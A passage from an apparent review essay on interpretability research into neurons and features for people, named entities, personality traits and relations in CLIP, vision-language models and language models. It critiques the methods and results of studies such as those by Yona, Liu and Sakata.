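To fill this gap they searched the web for photographs of 11 public figures "giving a speech at a microphone" and compared the neuron's typical response to each person. It responded most to Trump, and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The team removed photographs without a clear view of the face, but in pictures of speeches a lectern or banner often carries the speaker's name or slogan, and CLIP reads such text readily. When the team wrote "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, the model classified it as pizza with 83.7% confidence. Anyone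 testing a person neuron on photographs should therefore remove or cover any writing in them.

The Trump neuron also differs from Wang and colleagues' region-coding units, which group people who look alike. It groups Trump with his colleagues, "Make America Great Again" hats and talk of a border wall. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics, with the person producing the strongest response and related things producing weaker ones.

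### Who gets a neuron

CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a separate neuron for each. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Pence. Goh and colleagues found no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but they found one for *Friends* that responds to her. CLIP can also recognise something even when no one has found a neuron for it. OpenAI's staff noticed that it could often recognise that their own photographs came from San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco neuron.

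CLIP models differ in which people they have neurons for. Whether someone has a neuron seems to depend on how often they appear in the training pictures and how strongly people react to them. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every model the team examined. The training data dated from 2019, and the team suspects that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

Kim, Hannan and Kenyon (2017), in *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons*, had already relied on some people appearing more often than others. They used 5,763 face photographs to train and test a small network, and paired each with a picture of the person's printed name. The set included extra photographs of Halle Berry, for a total of 370. One unit came to respond to her face or her name when either was shown alone. Another responded to George W. Bush, who had the most photographs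 (530).

Frequency alone was not enough. The network used sparse coding, in which units compete so that only some are active for any input, and 306 of the 512 units in its final layer responded to both faces and names. In an ordinary feed-forward network with a matching structure and the same data, only 27 of 512 did. By design, faces and names met only in the final layer of both networks, so units that responded to both could appear only there.

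CLIP's image network has no such restriction, because faces and pictures of words enter through the same first layer. Goh and colleagues searched only the last convolutional layer, so their results don't show whether earlier layers lack person neurons. Lu and Wang counted units throughout CLIP, but only for categories such as faces and words. Measuring how person neurons are distributed across layers would require showing the network photographs, drawings and written names of the same people, then counting the units in every layer that prefer the same person in all three. The same count would be needed in an untrained network for comparison.

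### Pictures inside a language model

Many newer systems join a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns each patch of a picture into a vector, a small network called the projection converts the vectors to the size the language model needs, and the language model processes them alongside the text tokens. The language model's first layer therefore comes after the whole encoder. Some of these systems, such as LLaVA, use a CLIP encoder, so a search confined to the language model could miss person neurons in the encoder that had already responded to the face.

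Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied an unusually clean case. The language model, GPT-J, had learned only from text, and the encoder, BEIT, only from pictures. Nothing but the projection between them had learned from captions. The team scored each MLP neuron by its contribution to the first noun in the model's caption:

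score = activation × (change in the noun's output score per unit of activation).

They then translated the vector that each high-scoring neuron writes into the words it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 responds to patches showing horses and makes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely. Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5–10 of 28. The projection's output vectors were no closer in meaning to the picture than random vectors, so the conversion from image to words seems to happen inside the language model.

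Removing the top-scoring neurons for an image, up to 6,400 of about 459,000, cut the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers made little difference. Some drop was expected because the method selects neurons for their effect on the noun, but the size of the drop shows that the effect is concentrated in a small part of the network. The images showed everyday objects and scenes, so a model may link a face to a name in layers other than 5–10.

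In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) seem at first to contradict this. They examined all 352,256 MLP neurons in the language model of LLaVA 1.5, using 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions. For each neuron, they took the 50 examples with the highest activation and checked whether it was strongly active on several image patches, several text tokens, or both. They then plotted roughly the 10,000 clearest cases of each type. Neurons for pictures alone and for text alone were common in the early and middle layers and rare in the high ones, while multimodal neurons were more common in the high layers. InternVL 2.5 showed the same trend.

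The two studies define "multimodal" differently, so their results can both be correct. Schwettmann and colleagues' horse neuron responds to a picture and adds words to the model's output. If it stayed inactive when the model processed the word "horse", Xu, Lan and colleagues would classify it as a visual neuron, and they find many visual neurons in the early layers.

There is also some doubt about what the late multimodal neurons respond to. The text followed the picture, and attention lets each text token draw on everything before it, so a neuron that is active at the word "doughnuts" might be responding to information from the picture rather than to the word itself. Running the same description without the picture would distinguish these possibilities. The classification also doesn't require a neuron to respond to the same thing in pictures and text, although the example neurons that the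 team inspected usually did.

### From a known face to a name

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested how models handle faces they can name. A model saw one face and had to find the same person among four others. The team used only East Asian men to rule out easy cues such as gender and ethnicity. Some were celebrities and others were computer-generated strangers, and the same image generator produced new pictures of both. The team also checked which celebrities each model recognised, as any search for person units must. InternVL3.5 recognised so few that the team used Google's Gemma 3 instead, alongside Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

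The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 25. "Internal match" means choosing the face whose vectors in the language model's best-performing layer are most similar to those of the first face.

| Model | Known faces, answer | Unknown faces, answer | Known faces, internal match | Unknown faces, internal match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1 | 41.1 | 97.2 | 70.8 |
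| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9 | 65.7 | 92.8 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 | 42.1 |

Shahgir and colleagues argue that the models do better on known faces because they can name each face and compare the names. But the internal match was also better for known faces, so some of the advantage exists before the model answers. One possible cause is that the image generator has also learned the celebrities' faces and draws them more consistently than strangers' faces.

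To see where names appear, the team used the logit lens, which decodes the residual stream at each layer as though it were the model's final output. In one example from Gemma 3 12B, a patch from a picture of the singer Jungkook decoded to unrelated words such as "and" until about layer 30 of 48. At about layer 34 it decoded to "Jungkook", and in the deepest layers to "BTS", his group.

The model may recognise the face well before layer 34. The logit lens uses weights trained to read only the last layer, so it tends to miss information that earlier layers hold in another form. From layer 4 onwards in both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the words decoded from different known faces overlapped less than those decoded from different strangers' faces, although this measure fluctuated a good deal in the early layers. The logit lens also reads the whole residual stream, so it can't show whether one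 neuron or thousands supplied the name. An experiment could test this directly by switching off MLP neurons in the layers just before the name appears and checking whether other celebrities' names still appear.

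## Named people in language models

A text-only language model has to recognise people by their names, most of which span several tokens. Yona and colleagues searched for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one named person, place or thing. Their study is the main evidence that neurons for people lie in a language model's first layers.

### Finding one neuron per name

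The team tested seven models from five families: Qwen2.5-7B (base and instruction-tuned), Qwen3-8B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B. They took most of their 200 names from PopQA, a set of questions about entities in the Wikidata database, and favoured popular ones. The list has 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 other things, mostly film and television titles. The people include gods and legendary figures such as Thor and King Arthur.

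Each prompt combined a name with one of 100 attributes, such as "origin" or "role". If z is a neuron's activation at the last token of the name, standardised against the 399 generic prompts, the stability score is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

where both are taken across the prompts about that name. The neuron with the highest score anywhere in the network is the name's candidate entity cell.

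In Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of the winners were in layers 0–5, the two exceptions were "Power" (layer 22) and "Saw" (layer 27), so all 48 people had their top neuron in the first six layers. Yona and colleagues list the winner for every name and mark whether it passed a filter based on ablation. A tally of their list gives this profile:

| Layer | Names with top neuron here | People among them | Names passing the filter | People passing |
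|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 59 | 12 | 41 | 9 |
| 2 | 62 | 15 | 43 | 8 |
| 3 | 35 | 8 | 26 | 5 |
| 4 | 18 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 22 and 27 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 48 | 131 | 26 |

The filter included a check that the neuron lay in an early layer, so the 131 neurons that passed are not independent evidence about depth. This check may have excluded the two late neurons regardless of their effect on recall. All 16 neurons in layer 0 also failed the filter. Unless the check excluded that layer too, these neurons ranked highest for stability but had little specific effect on what the model could recall.

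### Suppressing and activating the neuron

For the ablation test, the team multiplied the neuron's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is normal and the bottom reference point is the model's performance on names it has never seen. At −3, suppressing the Obama neuron (number 10,941 in layer 2) cut recall of facts about Obama to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996.

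This result shows that recall about Obama depends on the direction the neuron writes in. Yona and colleagues describe it as evidence that the neuron itself is necessary, but a factor of −3 does more than switch the neuron off. If the neuron normally adds aw to the residual stream, switching it off removes aw, whereas this intervention subtracts 4aw. The milder ablation, with the factor at zero, tests whether recall depends on this particular neuron.

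The second test runs the other way. The team replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the hidden vector at X to the average for all entities. This tells the model roughly that X is an entity without indicating which one. They then set the entity cell's activation to

m + α(v − m),

where m is its value for the average entity and v its value when the real name is present. An α of 1 restores the normal activation. The team tried nine values up to 200 and kept the best one for each name.

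An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The 131 names that passed the filter came with 262 questions, and the model answered 109 of these correctly when given the name. For those 109 questions, activating the right neuron produced a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for either activating another entity's neuron or using the average vector alone. Activating up to five neurons instead of one worked for only one more name.

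This is a striking result for one neuron out of more than half a million. Choosing α separately for each name probably inflates the 63.3%, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, and at 200 the neuron is far outside its normal range. They also concede that scoring only the first token does not rule out priming. The Obama neuron might make "Michelle" more likely in any sentence, without the model retrieving who Obama's wife is. Asking many different questions about the same person would help settle this, but the team used two per name.

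The results for people are weaker than those for places. Only 26 of the 48 people (54%) passed the ablation filter, compared with 56 of the 82 places (68%). Single-word names passed more often than longer ones (11 of 16 compared with 15 of 32), though with so few names this could be chance. The single-word names that passed include "Paul", "Peter", "Jacob" and "Prince". The phrase "The role of Paul" does not identify a particular Paul, so a neuron that responds to it may respond to the name rather than to any one person.

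### Other spellings, other languages

A neuron that responds to a person rather than to a string of letters should also rank first when the name is written differently. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. The acronym and full name of the FBI also led to a single neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. The FBI example is the strongest because the two forms have no word in common. But each kind of variation was tested on only one entity, and only one of the three entities is a person.

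The findings hold up after instruction tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same neuron ranked first as in the base model for 190 of the 200 names, and 123 neurons passed the ablation filter. The two models share most of their training, so this comparison checks stability but provides little evidence about whether other networks work the same way.

Other networks mostly don't, or at least not as clearly:

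| Model | Names passing the ablation filter | Of these, names passing injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models from other families, the same neuron ranked first for only 30–50% of alternative forms of a name. Suppressing a neuron in OLMo also impaired recall about the control entity. Qwen3-8B falls in between, with 42 names passing a combined filter. In that model, the Obama–Trump comparison was noisy, so the team showed London and Paris instead. They chose that pair for its cleaner separation, so it is a poor guide to the typical case.

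Outside the Qwen models, the winning neurons were also generally deeper and spread over more layers. The 99% figure therefore describes only one model, and the study doesn't support a general claim that neurons for people are in the first layers.

### Why the score favours early layers

The stability score seems to favor early layers. At the last token of a name, the residual stream starts out as that token's vector, identical in every prompt. Only attention can add information about the preceding words, such as "The origin of" or "The role of", and it does so layer by layer. A neuron in the first few layers therefore receives nearly the same input in every prompt about Trump, and its activation hardly varies. A neuron in layer 20 receives much more information about the surrounding sentence.

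That variation greatly lowers the score. With two prompts, the standard deviation is half the gap between the two activations. For example, an early neuron with standardised activations of 10 and 10.5 would have a mean of 10.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so it would score 10.25²/0.25, or about 420. A later neuron with activations of 20 and 12 responds more strongly to the name in both prompts, but would score only 16²/4 = 64. With the same standard deviation of 4, it would need a mean of about 41 to match the early neuron's score.

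Yona and colleagues list among their limitations that they used two prompts per name, although they had 100 attributes to choose from. If the standardised activations of half a million neurons were independent random noise, nearly 700 of them would score above 420 because their two values happened to be close. Chance can't explain the early peak, since it would spread the high-scoring neurons evenly over the layers, and neurons selected by chance would not survive instruction tuning in 190 cases out of 200. The more likely problem is that many neurons in the early layers have genuinely steady activations, and that the score picks the steadiest of them.

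The baseline may add to the bias. The team recorded activations on the generic prompts at the final token, such as "in" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The standardised score therefore compares a neuron's activation at "Obama" with its activation at words like "in". Neurons in early layers depend mainly on the current token, so one that responds to names will often barely activate on such words. Its baseline standard deviation is then tiny, and dividing by it makes the score at "Obama" very large.

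(The score also squares the mean, so a neuron that is consistently far below its baseline ranks as high as one that is far above it.)

Yona and colleagues correctly point out that the search covered all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B and did not force the top-ranked units to be in early layers. The same score picked out deeper units in other model families, so something about Qwen2.5-7B must contribute to the early result. But the score favours units that respond similarly across contexts, which could still bias the ranking toward early layers. Ranking the same activations by a measure that doesn't favour such units would test this. Running the search on a randomly initialised Qwen would also help, since concept neurons already cluster in the first layer of an untrained BLOOM.

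A second problem is that the search selects only the best neuron for each entity. If layer 2 has the best neuron for Obama and layers 10 to 20 have fifty others nearly as good, the profile shows only layer 2. Studies of face units instead report the share of selective units in each layer, so the two kinds of profile should not be plotted on the same axis.

### The person or the last word

The stability score does not compare names with one another, so the same neuron could score highest for many of them. But nearly all of the 200 names have a top-scoring neuron that no other name shares, which is evidence that the neurons are fairly specific.

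Three exceptions are pairs of names that share a top neuron: "Helen of Troy" and "Troy", "Atlético de Madrid" and "Madrid", and "Empire of Japan" and "Japan". The only other pair in the list that ends in the same word, "Mexico" and "New Mexico", has different neurons. So in three of these four pairs, the neuron seems to track the final word. This is harmless for Japan, since both names refer to the same country at different times. It's a clear failure for Helen of Troy, and the ablation test showed this, because the shared neuron passed as a neuron for the city but failed as one for the woman.

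The test did not catch the case of Madrid, where the same neuron passed the test for both the city and the football club Atlético. Many facts about Atlético are also facts about Madrid, so damage to facts about one could easily affect facts about the other.

A good test of a person neuron would use people who share a surname. The Will Smith neuron passed the ablation filter, but these data don't show whether it also responds to Adam Smith. The FBI and Paris results show that some neurons respond to more than a particular word, but not that the Obama neuron stays inactive for Michelle Obama. The ablation test didn't check this, because its control was Trump, whose name shares no part with Obama's.

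The forum post *Localising recognition* shows how a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small, an older 12-layer model, can appear to recognise names by matching pairs of words. The search for the neuron began with five familiar two-word phrases, including "George Bush" and "hot dog", and five invented ones, such as "Shark car". The neuron was active for all the familiar phrases used in the search and none of the unfamiliar ones. Its main input came from an attention head that attends almost entirely to the previous token when the two words form a known pair, and spreads its attention over about five tokens when they don't.

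Under this explanation, the pairs that should activate the neuron can be predicted from the model's weights alone. The predicted pairs include "Tom Brady", "Hillary Clinton" and "Mexico City", but also "Italian Hills", "Pope Anna" and "Magic Tesla". The post attributes these false hits to imprecise matching, which training does little to correct because such pairs hardly ever occur in real text. A neuron like this detects that two words belong together. Because it responds to very many names, it is not a person neuron, though a search that used only famous names might count it as one.

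To count person neurons properly, a researcher could take 50 people, including several who share a surname and some known by two different names, such as Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. For each neuron, they would rank all the prompts by activation at the last token of the name and compute average precision for each person against the other 49. Prompts that use the name Clemens should also rank near the top for a Mark Twain neuron. The layer profile would be the number of neurons in each layer whose average precision exceeds a threshold, measured on wording not used in the search.

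### Telling entities apart in the whole residual stream

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, made the comparison that the stability score leaves out, but for whole layers instead of single neurons. They ran about 160,000 sentences that mention named entities through five models: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. At the last token of each name, they recorded the residual stream and reduced it to the 20 dimensions that best separate the entities. They then checked whether the vectors closest to an entity's average were mentions of that entity, and whether they included all of its mentions.

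A language model normally processes a name without access to the words that follow. Sakata and colleagues therefore gave the model each sentence twice in a row and used the second mention of the name, by which point the model had already processed the whole sentence.

The hard cases in the test include both ambiguous names ("Georgia" is a country and an American state) and entities with very different names (one basketball team is known as Saski Baskonia and as Taugrés). For ambiguous names in Llama-2 7B, the area under the curve, which summarises the separation, rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. For entities with several names, it rose from 0.3 to 0.81 and was lower again at layers 16 and 32. Over all the data, separation was best at a relative depth of about 0.2, which is layers 6–8 in this model.

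That is early, though slightly later than the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, and it supports the early-layer claim without relying on the stability score. At layer 0, the two Georgias were mixed together, so the model had barely begun to use the sentence to tell them apart. A neuron in the first layer or two is therefore unlikely to represent a particular person if the name is ambiguous, even if it responds to that name consistently.

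Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the model can use this information. They inserted the vector for a mention of, for example, San Diego into a prompt asking Llama-2 13B whether X was San Diego or San Francisco. With vectors from early layers, the model answered correctly about 74% of the time (chance is 50%). Layer 4 of 40 worked best. For individual entities, separation correlated only weakly with accuracy (r = 0.18).

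Their results on varied names temper the conclusions from the FBI and Paris examples. When an entity's names looked alike, Llama-2 7B gave the most common answer to a simple factual prompt 71% of the time, whichever name the prompt used, but this fell to 39% when the names looked very different. A model can evidently treat two names as the same organisation in one case but fail to do so in many others.

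None of this requires neurons dedicated to single entities. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) reconstructed names of several tokens from a model's hidden states, even for entities that had not appeared in training. A dedicated neuron can hardly explain this, since training would not have produced one for an entity absent from the data. At least for new names, the model must build a representation from parts it also uses for other things.

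### Features for names the model knows

Some studies address the simpler question of where a model recognizes a name as familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders in *Do I Know This Entity?*. These are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's residual stream as a sum of a few active features from a list of many thousands. Each feature is a direction in the stream, so a count of features is not a count of neurons.

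One study tested Gemma 2, a family of Google models, on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got them all wrong. Each feature's score was the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for features that respond to unknown entities. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

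Features in early layers were weaker and tied to one type of entity. Features that worked for players, films, cities and songs appeared in the middle layers, and Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend. This is further evidence that general features appear in later layers than the first response to a name. The best features respond to both LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, which makes them the opposite of a person neuron.

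These features affect the model's answers. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question in the test, including, in one example, where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-entity feature led it to give a made-up birth date for a fictitious player, Wilson Brown. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a similar effect in the newer Gemma-4-12B. Adding one direction at a single layer could raise refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, or lower refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero.

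Misspelled names gave different results for the unknown-entity feature and the entity cells. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity feature, whereas in Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings of "Barack Obama" still led to the Obama neuron. The models and names differ, so this contrast may mean little. But a model could also hold both signals at once, one identifying the likely person and the other marking the name as unfamiliar.

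Invented names may simply look odd, which weakens any comparison between them and famous names. To control for this, Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, also tested obscure but real names in four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four groups: athletes, writers, musicians and cities. A linear classifier trained on the residual stream separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly (AUC of 0.99 or more). It separated famous from obscure athletes just as well, although all of them have real Polish names.

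The classifier's accuracy rose sharply 15–30% of the way through the network and stayed high after that. Brzezinka took the activations at the end of the prompt, several tokens after the name, so attention first had to carry the information to that position. Familiarity may be available in earlier layers at the name itself.

A second measure gave a different depth. For each layer, Brzezinka calculated how concentrated the activity was among its MLP neurons. If neuron i has activation a_i, its share of the total is

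p_i = a_i² / (a₁² + a₂² + …),

and the sum of the squared shares is high when a few neurons dominate. This measure and a related one based on entropy also separated famous names from invented ones, but they worked best in a broad band around the middle of the network and varied a lot from one layer to the next. So even within one study, the same information seems early or central depending on how one looks for it. It would be tempting to conclude that famous names activate fewer neurons, as the grandmother-cell idea suggests. The reported scores can't show that, because they count a difference in either direction as a success.

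A model can also recognise a name without knowing facts about the person. The smallest model separated famous from invented athletes with near-perfect accuracy, but under the strictest grading it answered correctly for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest model answered correctly for 19.

A small forum study, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, looked for a common set of features behind this recognition. It used transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer using a larger number of sparse features. It found 106 features that were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. These features were most concentrated in layers 4–10.

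Removing all 106 shared features lowered the probability of the right answer by 1.8%, while removing 535 random features lowered it by 7.0%. The post concludes that the model does not use the shared features to recognise people, but the random set was about five times as large, and per feature the shared ones had a slightly greater effect. The post's other comparison is fairer because it removes equal numbers of features. Removing the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan and inactive for the invented "Michael Batkin" cut the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, and removing 4,697 random features had about the same effect. This suggests that the information is widely spread in Gemma 2 2B, although removing thousands of features may disrupt the model so much that it hardly matters which ones they are.

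### Neurons for personality traits

A model can also represent someone's personality without representing their identity. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) looked for neurons that respond to descriptions of the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. They used the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, 12 for each trait, and asked the model to name the trait each statement describes. Their main model was the 32-layer Llama 3 8B.

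Harada and Hamada ranked MLP neurons by average precision and took the top 1,000 for each trait. These neurons were concentrated in layers 6–11 and 16–19. Neurons for agreeableness were already common in the earliest layers, while those for negative emotionality and open-mindedness mostly appeared later. They suggest that instruction tuning, which rewards cooperative answers, could explain the early agreeableness neurons. Repeating the count in the base model would test this.

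The two bands lie deeper than the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, but the difference in methods alone could explain the gap. Harada and Hamada recorded each neuron at the last token of the prompt, which was always the same because every prompt ended with the same instruction. Information about the statement could reach that token only through attention, so their method is biased against the earliest layers, whereas the stability score is biased towards them. Neurons in the later band might also be responding to the answer the model is about to give, such as "Extraversion", instead of to the statement. Recording at the end of the statement, before the instruction, would help to separate the two.

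A linear classifier on the residual stream gave another profile. In every model tested, its accuracy rose steeply, was high by about a fifth of the way through, and stayed high to the end. The information was therefore available before most of the selective neurons appeared, and also in the layers between the bands.

Harada and Hamada found that the sets of neurons for different traits overlapped much less than chance would predict, and they take this as a sign that the traits have separate neurons. But the selection rule almost guarantees a low overlap, because a neuron that ranks the statements about extraversion first has to rank those about agreeableness lower, so it can't easily be selected for both.

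Their interventions affected the classifier much more than the model's own answers. They set the top 30% of neurons for one trait to extremely high values and those for the correct trait to extremely low ones. In layer 16, this made the classifier choose the intended trait more than 80% of the time in some cases. When they intervened on the top 30% across the whole model, its answers moved to the intended trait in at most about half of the trials. Changing only the neurons in layer 16 had almost no effect on the answers. The contrast with the single Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B may reflect a real difference between names and traits. A name always appears at a specific token, where a neuron can respond to it, while a trait has to be inferred from a whole sentence.

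## Relations in language models and in images

Unlike a name, which appears at a definite place in a sentence, a relation has no fixed form. "The CEO of NVIDIA is" and "Who runs NVIDIA?" call for the same fact, and a unit for the relation should respond to both. Liu and colleagues counted relation units in each layer and found them in the middle of a language model, but their prompts varied much less than these two examples.

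### Three thousand neurons for each relation

Liu and colleagues used the 12 relations with more than 300 facts each from the dataset that Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) published with *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. Six are about people: father, mother, occupation, instrument, sport and position in a sport. The other six link companies to chief executives and headquarters, landmarks to countries and continents, products to companies, and stars to constellations.

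For each relation, they ranked the 835,584 feed-forward neurons in Llama-2-7B by average precision (AP), where chance is about 0.2, and kept the top 3,000 (0.36%). They also kept the top 3,000 of the 1,310,720 in Llama-2-13B. Drawing different negative prompts changed the lists very little. Because the number kept was fixed, the lists don't show how many neurons separate a relation well.

Most of the neurons were in the middle layers of both models, except those for "mother" in the 13B model. Averaging activations over the whole prompt may have favoured these layers, because it makes a neuron that stays active at every token after "mother" easier to detect than one that responds only at the word itself. Neurons that stay active should be rarer in the earliest layers, because attention first has to carry the relation to the later tokens.

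### Switching the neurons off

To find out whether the models use these neurons, Liu and colleagues set all 3,000 to zero and asked about the 50 facts per relation that they had held back. They counted an answer as correct if its first two tokens matched the right answer. Accuracy fell markedly for most relations in both models, whereas zeroing 3,000 random neurons, averaged over ten draws, made little difference. Accuracy fell to zero only for the country of a landmark in the 13B model.

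Random neurons are a weak control because they come from all layers, while the relation neurons are concentrated in the middle. Neurons for another relation are a better control, since most of them are also in the middle layers. On average, removing one relation's neurons hardly affected the other eleven relations until about 3,000 to 10,000 neurons were removed. This is the study's best evidence that the neurons matter for one relation in particular.

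Removing the neurons for one relation did sometimes affect answers about another. In both models, removing the neurons for a person's sport hurt answers about the position they play, but not the other way round. Removing the "father" neurons hurt answers about mothers. In the 7B model, answers about mothers also improved after the removal of neurons for five of the other eleven relations. Liu and colleagues call this interference, but small gains are weak evidence for it. Each relation had 50 questions and changes were expressed relative to the original accuracy, so going from ten correct answers to eleven counts as a 10% improvement.

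The number of neurons that had to be removed to reduce accuracy varied widely between relations. In the 7B model, removing just 50 neurons (0.006% of the total) cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, and accuracy on instruments fell by a similar amount. Accuracy on occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 neurons were removed. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons. Constellations may be a special case, because the star's name often reveals the answer. In one prompt, for example, the model has to name the constellation of "50 Persei E", which is Perseus. Some of the 50 neurons might help the model change "Persei" to "Perseus" rather than recall which constellation the star belongs to.

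The neurons also seem to be partly redundant. The 7B model answered 103 of the held-back questions correctly with 1,000 neurons off but wrongly with 3,000 off. With only the additional 2,000 neurons off, it got 25 of those questions wrong. It got the other 78 wrong only when both groups were off, so either group could make up for the loss of the other.

Facts that survived the removal of 3,000 neurons tended to be more common in Dolma, an open text collection that stood in for Llama 2's unpublished training data. The difference was statistically significant in the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7B model (p = 0.11).

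A neuron can rank near the top of its kind on AP and still contribute little to the answer. Each activation is the product of two numbers, the gate and the second factor, which Liu and colleagues count as separate neurons. Removing the 3,000 best-ranked gates had about the same effect as removing the original 3,000 neurons, but removing the 3,000 best-ranked second factors had little effect on most relations. Setting either factor to zero also sets the product to zero, so the difference must come from which neurons each ranking selected.

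### How much the lists overlap

Two lists of 3,000 neurons drawn at random from 835,584 would share about

3,000 × 3,000 / 835,584 ≈ 11

neurons. The lists for "father" and "mother" share 2,053, and those for occupation and position in a sport share 297. That is about 190 and 28 times the chance figure.

However, 11 is too low a baseline, because the lists are concentrated in the same layers. If two lists have a₁ and b₁ neurons in the first layer, which has n₁ neurons in all, and so on for the other layers, the expected overlap is

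a₁b₁/n₁ + a₂b₂/n₂ + a₃b₃/n₃ + …

Each layer of the 7B model has 26,112 neurons by this definition. Two lists spread evenly over the same ten layers would share about 34 neurons by chance, and over the same five layers about 69. If both lists also consisted entirely of gates, they would share about 82 over ten layers. The overlap of 297 is still well above chance, but it is roughly four to nine times the chance level in these examples, rather than 28 times.

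Even a real overlap needn't mean that the model represents two relations in similar ways. The facts about fathers and mothers involve many of the same people, and the prompts have the same form, as in "Ronald Reagan's father is named?" and "Demi Moore's mother is named?" The prompts for occupation and position in a sport are the only ones in the set that end in "a?" before the word "Answer", as in "works as a?" and "plays as a?" If the negative prompts came equally from the other eleven relations, a neuron that responded only to this ending would have an AP of about 0.73 for either relation.

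The overlaps were quite different in the 13B model, where relations about location (headquarters, country, continent and constellation) shared many neurons. The two models learned from the same data, so which relations share neurons probably depends on the model's size or random starting weights.

### The relation or its wording

The main open question about these neurons is whether they respond to a relation or to the words that express it, such as "CEO". The English prompts use one wording for eight of the 12 relations and two for the other four, and the held-out questions use the same wordings.

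Switching the neurons off doesn't show whether they represent anything more abstract than the word "CEO". If the model can no longer detect that word, it will fail on questions about chief executives either way.

The depth of relation neurons is some evidence that they don't simply detect words. Most are deeper than the first layer, where a neuron can already detect a word and where Riemenschneider and Frank found most concept neurons in an untrained BLOOM. But a neuron in a middle layer could still be responding to information about a particular word that attention has copied to later tokens.

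Liu and colleagues translated the held-back questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, then switched off the 3,000 neurons they had found with English prompts. In the 7B model, accuracy fell in nearly all the languages. Switching off a neuron that detects only the English word "father" should not affect the answer to "Der Vater von Ronald Reagan heißt", so at least some of the neurons must do something more general than detect English words.

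The test is stronger for relations whose names differ more across languages. "CEO" also appears in the German, Japanese and Chinese prompts, and "instrument" and "continent" look much the same in several European languages. "Father" is a better case, since "Vater", "padre" and "père" are less alike. The test also only compares accuracy before and after the removal, without the random control used in the English test. A neuron that prepares the model to produce a certain kind of answer, such as the name of a city, would pass the test in every language even if it did not distinguish a company's headquarters from a country's capital.

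One of the exceptions was in the 13B model, where removing the neurons for a landmark's country eliminated correct answers in English but not in German. The English neurons for that relation seem to be specific to English.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the relation neurons respond to the kind of subject in the question. They repeated the search for 11 kinds of subject, such as companies, landmarks and stars, using short prompts such as "Lincoln has a", in which only the subject could be informative. In the 13B model, the neurons for the chief executive relation overlapped with those for companies, and the neurons for the continent relation overlapped with those for landmarks. But most neurons turned up in only one of the two searches, which suggests that relation neurons are not simply neurons for a kind of subject.

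That conclusion is probably right for many of the neurons, but the test exaggerates the separation. The two searches used different sentence forms, which would make the lists differ anyway. Using the same forms in both would reduce this problem. The fixed cut-off also means that a neuron ranked 2,900th for chief executives and 3,100th for companies counts as purely relational. Comparing each neuron's two AP values would avoid this.

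### Linear maps from subject to answer

A model may also represent a relation without any neurons dedicated to it. Hernandez and colleagues looked for relations in the way a model gets from a subject to an answer. Let s be the residual stream at the last token of the subject in some middle layer, and o the vector at the end of the prompt from which the model predicts its next token. The layers in between turn s into o through a long and complicated calculation. For some relations, a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

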